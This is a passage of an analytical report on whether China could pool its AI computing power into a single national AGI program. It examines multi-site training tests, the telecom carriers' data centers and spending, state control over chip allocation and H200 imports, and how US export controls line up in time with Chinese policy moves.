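| Two sites, sending data during calculation | 64.4 | 94% |
| Two sites, other traffic on the line | 171.1 | 35% |
| Two sites, other traffic but reserved capacity | 70.2 | 86% |
| Two sites, link cut to 0.4 Gb/s | 185.3 | 33% |
| One site, larger batch | 210.4 | 100% |
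| Two sites, larger batch | 214.8 | 98% |

The network engineering looks good. Other traffic on the line more than doubled the time per step when no capacity was reserved, and reserving capacity removed almost all of that delay. The result with the larger batch is also legitimate. In a pipeline, the later stages sit idle at the start of each step and the earlier stages are idle at the end. A larger batch spreads this lost time over more work, and frontier labs use even larger batches than this one.

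The test was much smaller than a real training run. At the speed of the 98 percent run, the 24 chips would take about 48 years to process the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V3. The white paper reports the speed of the runs but no finished model, so the test does not show that such a system would keep running for the weeks or months that real training takes. The test also does not account for Liu's figure of 16 seconds, since its steps took between 54 and 215 seconds. If Liu's test used the smaller batch and similar chips, it would have needed roughly 100 chips, which is still very few.

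According to the white paper, the laboratory designed its system for ordinary companies that adapt an existing model to their business, a job that might take a few dozen chips for three days. The paper calls the training of general-purpose frontier models "a game for a few people" and argues that a developer of such a model would want all of its chips in one room. If that were impossible, the developer would choose two or three sites in the same city, with the same owner and the same type of chip. The paper does describe "one supercomputer for the whole country" as a grand goal, an image that also appears in foreign reporting, but it means that customers could rent computing power as easily as they buy electricity.

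### Tests by telecom carriers

A test by China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, came much closer to a useful scale. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training* reports that the company trained a 177-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs over 500 kilometers of fiber, at 97 to 99 percent of the speed of a single data center. DeepSeek reported using twice as many GPUs to train V3, the base model for R1.

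The carrier used a 3,200 Gb/s link, eight times as fast as the one in the example above. At that speed, exchanging a full set of updates for 177 billion parameters takes less than a second, so the high efficiency is believable. However, the figures come from the company itself, and the fiber ran in a loop between Wuqing in Tianjin and Yinghai in Beijing, which are less than 100 kilometers apart. A loop is a fair test of how distance affects the signal, but it avoids the work of running two remote data centers under different managers.

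Other tests have covered longer distances. Shanghai AI Lab, China Telecom and China Unicom announced a run over 1,500 kilometers that mixed different types of chips. Purple Mountain Laboratories complains that such announcements give very little detail about how the tests worked, and that engineers set up most of the tests by hand. It also points out that none of the tests had dealt with chips that belong to different owners, which it considers a harder problem than the technical ones. Each owner has its own queues, security rules and network addresses, and a joint training run can't start until all the owners release their chips at the same time.

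### Work that needs less contact between sites

A national program could use a scheduling network without training everything as one job. In reinforcement learning, which labs use to improve a model after its initial training, many copies of the model attempt problems while another group of chips updates the weights based on the results. The copies need new weights only from time to time. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test with the training chips in one data center and the problem-solving chips in another. Each problem-solving chip waited 7.8 seconds for new weights with an ordinary transfer method. With the paper's method, the first two chips waited 2.5 seconds for the weights to arrive from the other data center, and the rest copied them locally.

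*基于分布式算力互联的大模型后训练成本优化技术综述* (Ning, Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to use linked computing to lower the cost of post-training large models. Three of its four authors work at a state telecommunications institute that advises on computing policy.

Producing synthetic data and running small experiments are even easier to spread out. The network could therefore help a national AGI effort even if it can't pre-train a frontier model, because it could take lesser jobs off the program's best cluster and free those chips for the main run. But companies would use the network for the same jobs, so seeing them there would be weak evidence of a program.

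### Mixed chips and idle data centers

Many of China's data centers contain a mix of chips from Nvidia and several Chinese makers. The chips differ in speed and memory and need different software. When they work on the same training step, the fastest have to wait for the slowest unless engineers divide the model to suit each type.

Purple Mountain Laboratories tested a mixed system by adding four Chinese BI150 cards to its 24 H20s, and reports an efficiency of 95 percent. The laboratory counted each BI150 card as one chip, although each contains two. Counting all eight chips lowers the efficiency to about 84 percent. The mixed run also used a faster communication method than the single-site run the laboratory compares it with. The mixed system worked and processed more data per second than the H20s alone, but a test with four added cards is little evidence of whether thousands of chips from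 five or six makers can be joined.

Many of the western data centers are also partly empty. Hanso cites a Beijing industry association's finding that customers used 34 to 41 percent of the racks in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters. Some analysts joke that the program has become "Eastern Data, Western Storage", because companies store files in the west and do their computing elsewhere. Local governments built the centers because of subsidies and cheap land, without finding customers first. Some jobs could not run on the western machines because they had the wrong hardware or software.

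By July 2026, China had a shortage of advanced computing capacity while lower-grade capacity sat idle. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) attributes the shortage to the growing use of language models and AI agents, and the idle capacity to incompatible software, poor matching of supply with demand and inadequate scheduling. Both can happen at once because a customer who needs thousands of new chips with fast connections can't use idle older chips instead.

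Better scheduling could put some of the idle machines to work on smaller jobs, but it would help less with a frontier training run, which needs the kind of chip that is already scarce. Having idle machines alongside a chip shortage is consistent with a response to scarcity, combined with industrial policy that paid for too many buildings. An analyst would not expect this if one program had controlled construction from the beginning.

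### What the national totals measure

Officials usually give China's computing power in operations per second. One PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations per second, and one EFLOPS is a thousand times as much. The monitoring system at Peng Cheng Laboratory covers 1.37 million PFLOPS of AI computing power. If this is 72 percent of the total, China has about 1.9 million PFLOPS, or 1,900 EFLOPS.

These totals add up each chip's theoretical top speed, whether or not anyone is using the chip. They also depend on the precision of the arithmetic. Hanso gives a total of 268 EFLOPS for all Chinese data centers in September 2024, measured in 32-bit arithmetic (FP32). AI training mostly uses formats of 16 bits or fewer, in which an Nvidia H100 can do about 15 times as many operations per second. Anyone who compares the two totals without checking the format could mistake a change of units for a sevenfold increase.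 Some regional figures also differ in format, since Ningxia reports its capacity in 16-bit operations while several other hubs use FP32.

Above all, the national total doesn't measure how well the data centers are connected. A thousand data centers with one PFLOPS each have the same total as a single cluster with 1,000 PFLOPS, but only the cluster could train a large model quickly. The 24 H20s in the 2,000-kilometer test have a theoretical speed of about 3.6 PFLOPS in a 16-bit format. If the national figure uses the same format, the test connected about 1/380,000 of the computing power that Peng Cheng can monitor.

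To estimate how large a model China could train, analysts should therefore look at the size of its largest single cluster, or of its largest group of clusters connected by very fast links. The country's total computing power is more useful for estimating how many people and companies could use AI at once.

### Signs of a move from scheduling to aggregation

Official technology targets already treat scheduling and aggregation separately. In February 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2025) invited companies and institutes to compete for support on 22 computing tasks. One is to develop software that can manage at least five computing centers and assign jobs among them, which would improve scheduling. Another is to develop the transmission equipment that aggregation needs, which must send 1,600 Gb/s on a single wavelength of light between parts of a "distributed" AI center,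 with a delay of no more than 30 microseconds in each device. The ministry plans to have outside institutions evaluate the results.

The clearest physical sign would be two or three large sites with the same type of chip, connected by dedicated fiber carrying thousands of gigabits per second. These sites would probably be close together, as the white paper predicts, so an analyst who watches only the long lines between east and west could miss them.

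A platform would also assign chips differently if it were training one model across several sites. When it only schedules jobs, many customers share each data center, and their jobs start and stop at different times. A single training run would reserve thousands of chips at several sites for weeks, and those chips would start together and all stop when something failed. Published tests would grow from 1,024 chips to 10,000 or more, run for weeks, and produce a finished model that outsiders could compare with one trained at a single site.

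Control over the job queue is especially important for judging whether there is a national program. In one of Purple Mountain Laboratories' tests, other jobs had taken the free chips in Qingyang. The scheduler gave the user the option to evict a lower-priority job, and the new job started once the user agreed. The software can coordinate such evictions across data centers with different owners if the owners accept a common ranking of priorities. At present this is a feature of a research system. If a state body gained the authority to set the ranking nationwide, it could reserve frontier compute for one lab by putting that lab's training runs at the top, without owning any data centers.

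Training one model across several data centers would by itself be weak evidence of a single national effort, because private companies have good reasons to link their own sites. Suppose an analyst who puts the probability of such an effort at 5 percent learns that a Chinese company has trained a model at two of its data centers. If the chance of this happening was 50 percent with a national effort and 40 percent without one, her estimate would rise only to about 6 percent. A training run that used 10,000 frontier chips from several competing owners would be much stronger evidence. If the chance of that was 30 percent with a national effort and 2 percent without one, it would raise her original estimate to about 44 percent. The existence of the network should hardly change her estimate, since China began building it before large language models became a national priority.

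## Telecom carriers and central enterprises as owners of AI data centers

China's three telecom carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, are central enterprises, so the state already owns their data centers and could start with them if it wanted first claim on the country's data centers. The carriers are moving their spending from phone networks to AI computing, and in mid-2026 they reported having about a tenth of the country's AI computing capacity. Even if the state took all of that capacity for one program, the program would still need other owners' chips to control most of the country's compute.

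### Capacity and spending

The table draws mainly on three half-year reports: China Mobile's *2026 Interim Results* (2026), China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) and China Unicom's *2026 Interim Results Announcement* (2026). The spending plans of China Mobile and China Unicom come from Ning's *China’s Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power Amid AI Boom* (2026). The figure for China Telecom's plan is less certain because it is the company's budget of 73 billion yuan multiplied by a 35 percent share that appears only in the AI-generated summary of Caixin Global's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026).

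| | China Mobile | China Telecom | China Unicom |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capacity, June 2026 | 112.7 EFLOPS, including rented chips | 70.8 EFLOPS of its own; 118.8 with partners' chips | Over 45 EFLOPS |
| Planned spending on computing, 2026 | 37.8 billion yuan | About 25.5 billion yuan | About 17.5 billion yuan |
| Largest clusters | Several with over 10,000 chips each | Four with 10,000 chips each | Centers with 10,000 chips |
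| Reported use | Over 90% of capacity in service | 94% of AI capacity | Over 74% of all server cabinets |

Excluding the chips of China Telecom's partners, the three carriers had roughly 229 EFLOPS. That is 10.5 percent of the industry ministry's national total of 2,185 EFLOPS for the end of June, reported by Digital China Summit (2026), or 9.5 percent of the 2,400 EFLOPS that a data official gave for the same date, quoted by Internet Info Agency (2026). These percentages are approximate because China Mobile counts 16-bit operations, as World Internet Conference (2026) does for the national total in March, but the other two carriers don't specify a format. The share the carriers own is probably lower, since some of China Mobile's chips belong to others.

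The carriers' share also seems to be falling. The data official's total was 50.9 percent higher than at the end of 2025, which implies that the country had about 1,590 EFLOPS at that time. The carriers reported about 184 EFLOPS in their annual results, or 11.5 percent of that total. By the end of September the ministry's total had reached 2,592 EFLOPS, according to ITHome's *工信部：我国已建成 5G 基站 525.4 万座，千兆光网 10G PON 端口达 3340 万个* (2026), so the country had added more capacity in three months than the carriers had in total.

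The falling share of chips held by state-owned companies is only moderate evidence against a national program. Their share should be rising if Beijing were gathering chips for a program in its own companies, but the state could also run one on private companies' chips. If a falling share had a probability of 0.4 with a program and 0.7 without one, it would lower an estimated 5 percent chance that a program exists to about 3 percent.

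### Comparison with the private companies

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent don't seem to publish totals in the same unit as the carriers, but their chip purchases allow a rough comparison. TechIntelPro's *Omdia China Hyperscalers Push AI Innovation Despite GPU Limits* cites an estimate that these and similar Chinese firms stockpiled over a million Nvidia H20s in 2024, mostly for internal projects such as training their own models. An H20 has a theoretical speed of about 0.15 PFLOPS, so a million of them supply 150 EFLOPS, two-thirds of what the carriers had a year and a half later. This leaves out the private companies' other chips. The estimate may be a little high, since Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts all legal deliveries of Nvidia chips to China that year at roughly one million.

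Together, the carriers plan to spend about 81 billion yuan in 2026. Alibaba alone announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about 127 billion a year.

Alibaba and ByteDance also train models in Southeast Asian data centers, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Zakaria estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that Chinese users can access the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). The carriers' 229 EFLOPS is equivalent to about 230,000 H100s, at roughly one PFLOPS each in 16-bit arithmetic.

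### Why the carriers build data centers

Carriers already have the long-distance fiber that remote data centers need, and they have been acquiring sites for years. In 2011, China Telecom began work on a data center outside Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, more than a decade before the government launched Eastern Data, Western Computing. The carriers also have close ties to government customers. China Mobile's medical imaging cloud, for example, connects nearly 1,900 hospitals.

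State telecom carriers can also build where private companies would rather not. *Energy and AI Coordination in the 'Eastern Data Western Computing' Plan* (Stokols, 2025) suggests that the remote hubs in Gansu and Ningxia might struggle to attract much investment from anyone else. Local governments also offer incentives. Guizhou, for example, gave data centers five-year tax exemptions and a reduced corporate tax rate of 15 percent.

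State ownership lets the carriers borrow cheaply, but they have hardly needed to. China Telecom's debt, excluding leases, is about 8.5 billion yuan, or 1 percent of its assets. The carriers can buy chips with cash from their phone and broadband customers.

The carriers also have a commercial reason to build data centers. In the first half of 2026, profit fell by about 6 percent at China Mobile, 15 percent at China Telecom and 35 percent at China Unicom, partly because of a change in value-added tax, but computing was still growing. The Standard's *China Unicom's profit drops 33.6pc for first three quarters* (2026) reports that Unicom's computing revenue rose 12.2 percent over nine months while its total revenue barely moved. A carrier with no interest in AGI would probably also have shifted toward computing.

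SASAC has pushed in the same direction since February 2024, when it told central enterprises to build AI computing centers faster and launched an "AI+" campaign to spread AI through their industries. Ten of them pledged to let outside AI developers apply the technology in their operations. SASAC has since graded companies' research programs and publicized good datasets and uses of AI. In its half-year report, China Telecom mentions an A grade for its cloud computing work, two datasets on one SASAC list and a network management project on another. These measures are typical of industrial policy. They give managers who want a good evaluation a reason to find many uses for AI, but no reason to give their chips to a rival's model.

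### The carriers' own models

China Telecom and China Mobile train their own models, called Xingchen and Jiutian. In 2024 China Telecom announced two language models trained entirely on Chinese chips, one with 115 billion parameters and one with a trillion. It is now developing a new generation with "ultra-large" parameter counts. China Mobile claims that its 35-billion-parameter Jiutian model ranks second in the world among lightweight models, according to The Star's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more than 50 times as many parameters as that Jiutian model.

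China Telecom lists prizes at AI conferences, a top-three place on a robotics benchmark and first place on a security test, but none of these results puts its models among the best general-purpose ones. The carriers also sell access to other developers' models. China Telecom's platform has 142 large models and China Unicom's has over 200. This looks more like the behavior of a distributor than of a company hoping to lead the field with its own model, though such a company might also do it for the revenue.

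### Who uses the capacity

A carrier can rent out space or computing power. In colocation, it rents out space, supplying the building, electricity and connections while the customer brings its own chips. When it rents out computing power, the carrier also provides the chips and charges for time on them, or runs a model and charges per token. Because colocation customers own their chips, counting every machine in a carrier's building as the state's would greatly overstate what the state owns.

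China Telecom's data centers have a power capacity of nearly 8 gigawatts. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so enough H100s to match the combined speed of China Telecom's own AI chips would need about 100 megawatts. Even if the company's chips needed four times as much, they would account for only 5 percent of the capacity. The rest must be for ordinary servers, customers' machines, or racks that are still empty.

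The chairmen's statements in the three half-year reports name no AI lab as a tenant and give no rents or contract lengths. China Mobile and China Telecom invested in DeepSeek's second funding round, which makes DeepSeek a plausible customer but doesn't prove that it rents their chips. DeepSeek's prospectus for its Shanghai listing may show which suppliers it pays most.

The carriers don't report how much of their capacity is used for inference or by government either. All three are promoting "token operations", which means selling model output, so they at least expect to grow in inference. Corvino guesses in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that surveillance, military and industrial systems account for about 19 percent of the chips busy with inference nationwide at any moment. He is less confident in this number than in any other in his estimate. The share is probably higher at the carriers,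 given their customers.

Paying customers must be using a good part of China Mobile's AI computing capacity. The company's revenue from AI computing services was 5.3 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than double that of a year earlier. If its capacity averaged about 100 EFLOPS, that is roughly 12 yuan (about $1.80) an hour for every H100-equivalent, including idle ones.

These results are hard to reconcile with the empty western data centers of earlier years, or with Corvino's assumption that only about 20 percent of China's AI chips are working at any moment. Part of the difference probably comes from how use is defined. A carrier may count a chip as used when someone has rented it, even if it sits idle overnight. China Mobile counts only equipment in service, while Corvino includes chips in transit and in storage. Still, demand no longer seems weak in the carriers' AI business,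 though it may be at their older data centers.

### A reserve for the state or a landlord's business

The carriers' computing capacity could be a reserve that officials plan to turn over to one AGI program, or a business that rents to whoever pays. The same buildings would serve either purpose, so an analyst has to look at how the carriers equip them and who has first claim on them.

China Mobile has set up an Office of Computing Power to plan and schedule its own machines centrally. China Telecom's Xirang platform also includes machines owned by others, which supply 48 of its 118.8 EFLOPS. TelecomLead's *China Telecom reveals AI deployment strategy during first-half* described an earlier stage, when 39 partners had connected 22 EFLOPS. Partners who connect their chips to sell spare computing time haven't necessarily agreed to give them up. None of the three carriers has reported a rule that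 gives one lab's jobs priority.

For now, the types of chip involved favor the landlord explanation. Xirang has to support more than 20 of them, and that mixture suits many small customers much better than one large training run. China has banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs*. If the ban covers the carriers' new sites, those sites will use Chinese chips while the leading private labs go abroad to use Nvidia's. A state might accept this if it valued independence from foreign suppliers above speed.

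The largest clusters are big enough to repeat the largest training run behind any Chinese model released by October 2026. By Zakaria's figures, 10,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips equal between 3,400 and 7,700 H100s, depending on the chip model. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, which is optimistic, they could finish that run in 11 to 25 weeks. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take a year or more. If China Telecom's four clusters use these chips, they hold between a fifth and two-fifths of the company's own AI capacity, and the rest is in smaller groups.

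China Mobile has nodes in all 31 provincial-level regions and 1,500 small ones near users, a layout that suits a service business. But China Mobile and China Telecom both have very large data centers outside Hohhot, close to each other and to cheap power. New high-capacity fiber between these data centers could be a sign of joint training.

China Telecom helped build a very large computing system from Chinese chips for the state-run Peng Cheng Laboratory, and the project won a top national science award for 2025. China Unicom also reports a first prize for very large Chinese-made computing systems, apparently the same award. The award is probably the best evidence for a reserve, because it shows that the carriers have experience building at scale for a state lab. That experience makes a joint program easier to start, but it doesn't show that anyone has decided to start one.

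### Powers to take over computing capacity

Chinese law gives the state several ways to requisition property. The Civil Code allows it in emergencies such as disasters and epidemics, and requires the state to return the property and pay compensation. Under the National Defense Mobilization Law, the state can requisition civilian equipment and facilities once it has ordered a mobilization and its own reserves fall short. The National Intelligence Law lets intelligence officers requisition communications equipment, sites and buildings, or get priority in using them. Telecom regulations let the industry ministry call on carriers' facilities in an emergency, with the cabinet's approval, to keep important communications working.

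None of these laws was written for AI training, and they would be poorly suited to months of training in peacetime. No public report describes the state using any of them to obtain AI computing capacity.

The state would hardly need requisition powers at the carriers. It controls the parent companies and chooses their leaders, so it could have them rent their best clusters to a chosen lab under an ordinary contract. This might still show in the carriers' accounts. If the lab paid very little, revenue from AI computing would grow more slowly than capacity. If it paid the full price, the carriers would depend heavily on one customer. A requisition order to Alibaba or ByteDance would be more informative, because the state has no owner's rights over their data centers. Neither an owner's instruction nor a requisition order would cover chips in Malaysia, although officials could pressure the Chinese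 companies that rent them.

### Where the ownership data run out

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the most detailed public count of who owns the world's AI chips, is of little help inside China. It puts all Chinese companies in one category, leaves out smuggled chips, and assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, not the lab that uses them. Zakaria divides China's supply by how the chips were obtained. He estimates that chips inside the country amount to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.9 million implied by the official total for March. The agreement makes the total more believable, though the official count may omit smuggled chips. Neither source divides the total by owner.

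Smuggled chips are the largest gap in the ownership record. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's compute. Even the low figure exceeds the reported capacity of all three carriers. The smuggled chips include some of the best in China, and their owners have good reason to hide them. A program that held most of them could have more frontier-grade compute than the carriers without any of it appearing in a company's accounts.

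## Chip allocation among firms, and export controls as an explanation

Officials who decide which lab gets the next batch of chips can favor one lab without owning any data centers. Since 2025, Chinese officials have reportedly influenced both main legal sources of new AI chips in China, domestic factories and imports from Nvidia. They have steered factory capacity toward one chipmaker, Huawei, but the finished chips have gone to competing labs. American export controls explain much of the shortage behind this rationing, but not why the Chinese government turned away hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips that the US government was willing to let Nvidia sell.

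### Chinese-made chips

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had begun intervening in how SMIC distributes its output, to prioritize Huawei. Asia Business Daily's *China Faces AI Chip Shortage Amid U.S. Restrictions* (2025) and TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* both relay this report, so they are not independent evidence. If the report is accurate, Huawei's large share of SMIC's advanced capacity is probably due partly to official pressure and partly to the two companies' close work together.

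Priority for Huawei doesn't mean priority for one AI lab, because Huawei trains its own PanGu models but also sells its Ascend chips to companies that compete with them. UDN's *陸全力追趕美AI晶片 先進晶圓月產拚增15倍至逾50萬片* reports that Huawei expected to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, half of them from its newest series.

The most specific figure for one lab's chip allotment comes from a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held in May 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, Liang said he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and got 16,000. Huawei could make about 750,000 that year for all Chinese AI companies, and he expected the shortage to last around three years. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that the transcript is genuine. If it is, DeepSeek, which some observers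 consider China's national champion, received about 2 percent of the supply.

Other labs seem to have done at least as well. TechNode reported that ByteDance planned to spend more than 40 billion yuan on Ascend chips in 2026, after buying almost none in 2025. At an assumed 200,000 yuan each, that would buy 200,000 chips, though ByteDance may not receive that many. The state-run Global Times reported Zhipu's claim that its GLM-5.3-Flash model ran on a cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips during a trial before its release (Chen 2026, *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*). The trial processed 62 trillion tokens, apparently by answering users, so it provides little evidence about training, and Zhipu may have rented the cluster. Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on chips it designed itself, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese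 AI labs*.

These figures leave most of Huawei's output unaccounted for. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says Huawei has installed many of its newest chips at one very large site in Horinger County, Inner Mongolia. Even this site has only about 7 percent of the computing power of the largest American data center. The article doesn't name the site's users, and an analyst looking for a program that takes most of the new Chinese chips should start by identifying them.

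### Pressure to buy Chinese

Chinese officials also try to decide which chips labs buy. According to UDN's account of another Wall Street Journal report, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned big AI companies that anyone who refused to use Chinese chips was a traitor. Regulators privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia and publicly questioned whether its products were secure. In July 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip.

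The government's spending follows the same policy. The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push* (2026) describes a plan to spend 2 trillion yuan on data centers over five years, with at least 80 percent of the technology coming from local suppliers. Private companies have been slower to switch. In a June 2026 survey cited in the same article, Chinese technology executives said 30 percent of their AI chip budgets went to Chinese chips and expected this to reach 46 percent within a year. If these companies were under a single command, they probably would not still have been spending 70 percent of those budgets on foreign chips.

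The policy helps Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads and other chip designers but makes work harder for the labs. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek is now training its next flagship model, V5, on Ascend chips. People familiar with the work told the Wall Street Journal that success would show Chinese chips can handle frontier training.

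### Approvals for Nvidia's H200

In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a two-year-old chip about six times as powerful as the H20. The US Treasury would take 25 percent of each sale. The Chinese government then had to decide whether to let the chips in, and its central planning agency, the NDRC, reviewed every purchase.

In January 2026 the Chinese government asked some companies to stop ordering H200s while it considered requiring them to buy Chinese chips, according to The Independent Singapore's *China asks Chinese tech firms to halt Nvidia H200 orders* (2026). Later that month it reportedly cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 in total, while Chinese companies had ordered over two million, according to MPost's *China Clears Major Tech Firms To Buy Over 400K Nvidia H200 Chips* (2026). Yet in late April, Trivium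 China's *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026) cited the US commerce secretary's statement that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China.

The shortage eventually forced China to make a small concession. In July The Information reported that China would let some of its biggest AI companies buy a limited number of H200s. In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 and that a few other companies could soon get similar shipments, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 chips reach China in small shipments, FT reports*. Reuters could not immediately verify the Financial Times report.

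Washington had cleared the companies to buy up to 100,000 chips each, but Beijing told them to keep the rest in Hong Kong, outside the mainland's customs border. This was close to a refusal, because Hong Kong has limited data center capacity. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* calculates that 100,000 H200s need about 125 megawatts, while all of Hong Kong's data centers have about 581. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a Reuters report that in November Beijing was still withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. At the same rate, those chips would need 750 megawatts, more than all of Hong Kong's data centers have.

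An H200 has about the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so 600,000 H200s would have added about a third to the estimated 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China. Trivium China calls the refusal "a huge mistake" that protects chipmakers at the expense of AI labs. The refusal is also what one would expect from industrial policy. A government trying to reach AGI quickly would have a strong reason to take the chips, although it might refuse them if it feared hidden backdoors or a sudden loss of supply partway through its program.

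### Chips spread over rivals

In *AI 2027*, more than 80 percent of China's new chips go to one development zone soon after the program begins. In 2026, by contrast, the NDRC reportedly gave equal shipments to two fierce competitors. According to Liu's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*, the industry ministry has signaled that it may allow two rivals, ByteDance and Alibaba, to buy a new Nvidia chip for professional computers.

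The shipments added up to only about 1 percent of the computing power in the country, but they were large enough to matter for training. In about two months, 10,000 H200s running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed could repeat the largest training run behind any Chinese model released by October 2026. So the state gave each of two competing companies enough chips for a frontier run by Chinese standards, whereas a single program would stop such runs or take them over.

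Suppose an analyst thinks the probability that Beijing would have refused most of the H200s and divided the rest among rival firms is 0.1 if it had a single national effort and 0.4 if it didn't. If she had put the probability of such an effort at 5 percent, it would fall to about 1.3 percent. If she used 0.2 instead of 0.1, because a national program might run on Huawei chips and leave Nvidia's to everyone else, it would fall to about 2.6 percent. The refusal and the division are parts of one policy, so she should count them as one piece of evidence.

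The approval system deserves more attention than its results so far. Because the NDRC approves each purchase, it could start favoring one lab without announcing it, by not acting on the other labs' applications. Those labs would probably complain to journalists, though, as they have about other shortages.

### Chips that companies already own

Deciding who gets new chips is a much milder power than taking chips from companies that have them. Most of a country's compute at any moment is in chips bought earlier, so to give a program a majority of it quickly, a government would have to make companies surrender or share their chips.

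None of these reports describes officials moving chips from one company to another. The order to keep H200s in Hong Kong limits where companies may use their chips, but doesn't give the chips to anyone else. According to UDN, Beijing has encouraged Huawei and other chip companies to license manufacturing techniques to one another, but this leaves each lab in charge of the chips it has. Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek restricted its chatbot in mid-November to free up computing power for training, but DeepSeek was moving resources between its own projects.

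A forced handover of chips would be difficult to keep quiet at Alibaba or Tencent, whose executives discuss their chip supply with investors every quarter. A handover of smuggled chips would be easier to hide, since their owners would struggle to complain openly. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence about the big listed companies than about the whole country.

### American measures and Chinese moves by date

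American export controls, rather than a national AGI program, could explain much of the consolidation. If the controls caused it, Chinese moves should come after them, and the companies they hurt most should change first.

The United States restricts chip exports mainly through rules that cover a type of product for a whole country and through entity listings, which require suppliers to get a license to serve a named organization. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limited China's access to advanced chips, supercomputers and the equipment to make them (Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls*). A year later it extended the controls to weaker chips and more countries, and listed 13 organizations for their work on AI chips (Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*). Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through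 New Interim Rules* reports another 140 listings in December 2024. BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025 for allegedly aiding China's military modernization. The company disputed the factual basis, according to an opinion article in Hindustan Times, *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*.

| Date | American measure | Chinese move |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | | State chip fund ("Big Fund"); plan for self-sufficiency in chips |
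| 2017–2018 | Controls on the telecom firm ZTE | First "national team" platforms; Peng Cheng Laboratory |
| 2019 | Listings of Huawei, the supercomputer maker Sugon, SenseTime and iFlytek | Ten more companies get platforms |
| February 2022 | | Eastern Data, Western Computing |
| October 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips | |
| March 2023 | Listing of the server maker Inspur | |
| July 2023 | | Standards group for language models |
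| October 2023 | Wider controls; listings of the chip designers Biren and Moore Threads | |
| December 2023 | | Goal of an integrated national computing network |
| February 2024 | | SASAC tells central enterprises to build AI data centers faster |
| December 2024 | 140 listings, mostly in chipmaking | |
| January 2025 | Listing of Zhipu | National AI fund |
| March 2025 | Listings of Inspur subsidiaries and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | |
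| April 2025 | Halt to H20 sales | |
| May 2025 | Warning to data centers that train models for Chinese companies | |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Alliance of model developers and chipmakers |
| August 2025 | | National platform joins smaller ones from ten regions |
| November 2025 | | Reported intervention in SMIC's output |
| December 2025 | H200 sales allowed | |
| June 2026 | | National AI fund invests in DeepSeek |
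| November 2026 | Controls on overseas data centers | |

The Big Fund, the national-team platforms, Peng Cheng Laboratory and the data center program all began before October 2022, so the export controls imposed that month can't have caused them. CSIS, a Washington research institute, points out that self-sufficiency in chips was already an industrial priority for China by 2015, and that American actions against ZTE and Huawei in 2018 and 2019 made it a national security priority as well. The controls seem to have strengthened policies that Beijing already had.

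The eight later moves in the table fit the controls explanation a little better, since seven of them came within six months after the United States tightened its rules. But it tightened its rules so often that 28 of the 49 months from November 2022 to November 2026 fall within six months after some measure, so chance alone would put four or five of the eight moves in those months. Several of the moves took longer than six months to plan, and a different list of moves would give a different count.

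When Washington loosened its rules to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 in July 2025 and its H200 that December, Beijing discouraged or blocked purchases both times. According to UDN, senior Chinese officials were insulted when the US commerce secretary said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth-best" product would keep it dependent on American technology. Scarcity explains why officials rationed the chips China had, but not why they refused more. Industrial policy and security control can explain the refusals.

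### Which companies changed, and when

Companies turned to Chinese chips at different times, mostly after losing access to foreign ones. Huawei faced restrictions first, in 2019, and became the center of the domestic chip effort. TechNode attributes ByteDance's planned Ascend purchases partly to the halt in H20 supplies in April 2025 and partly to rapid growth in the use of ByteDance's models. Zhipu, added to the US Entity List in January 2025, has since worked with Huawei to adapt its systems to Ascend chips. Moonshot, which could still rent chips abroad, preferred foreign data centers until the rules changed in November 2026.

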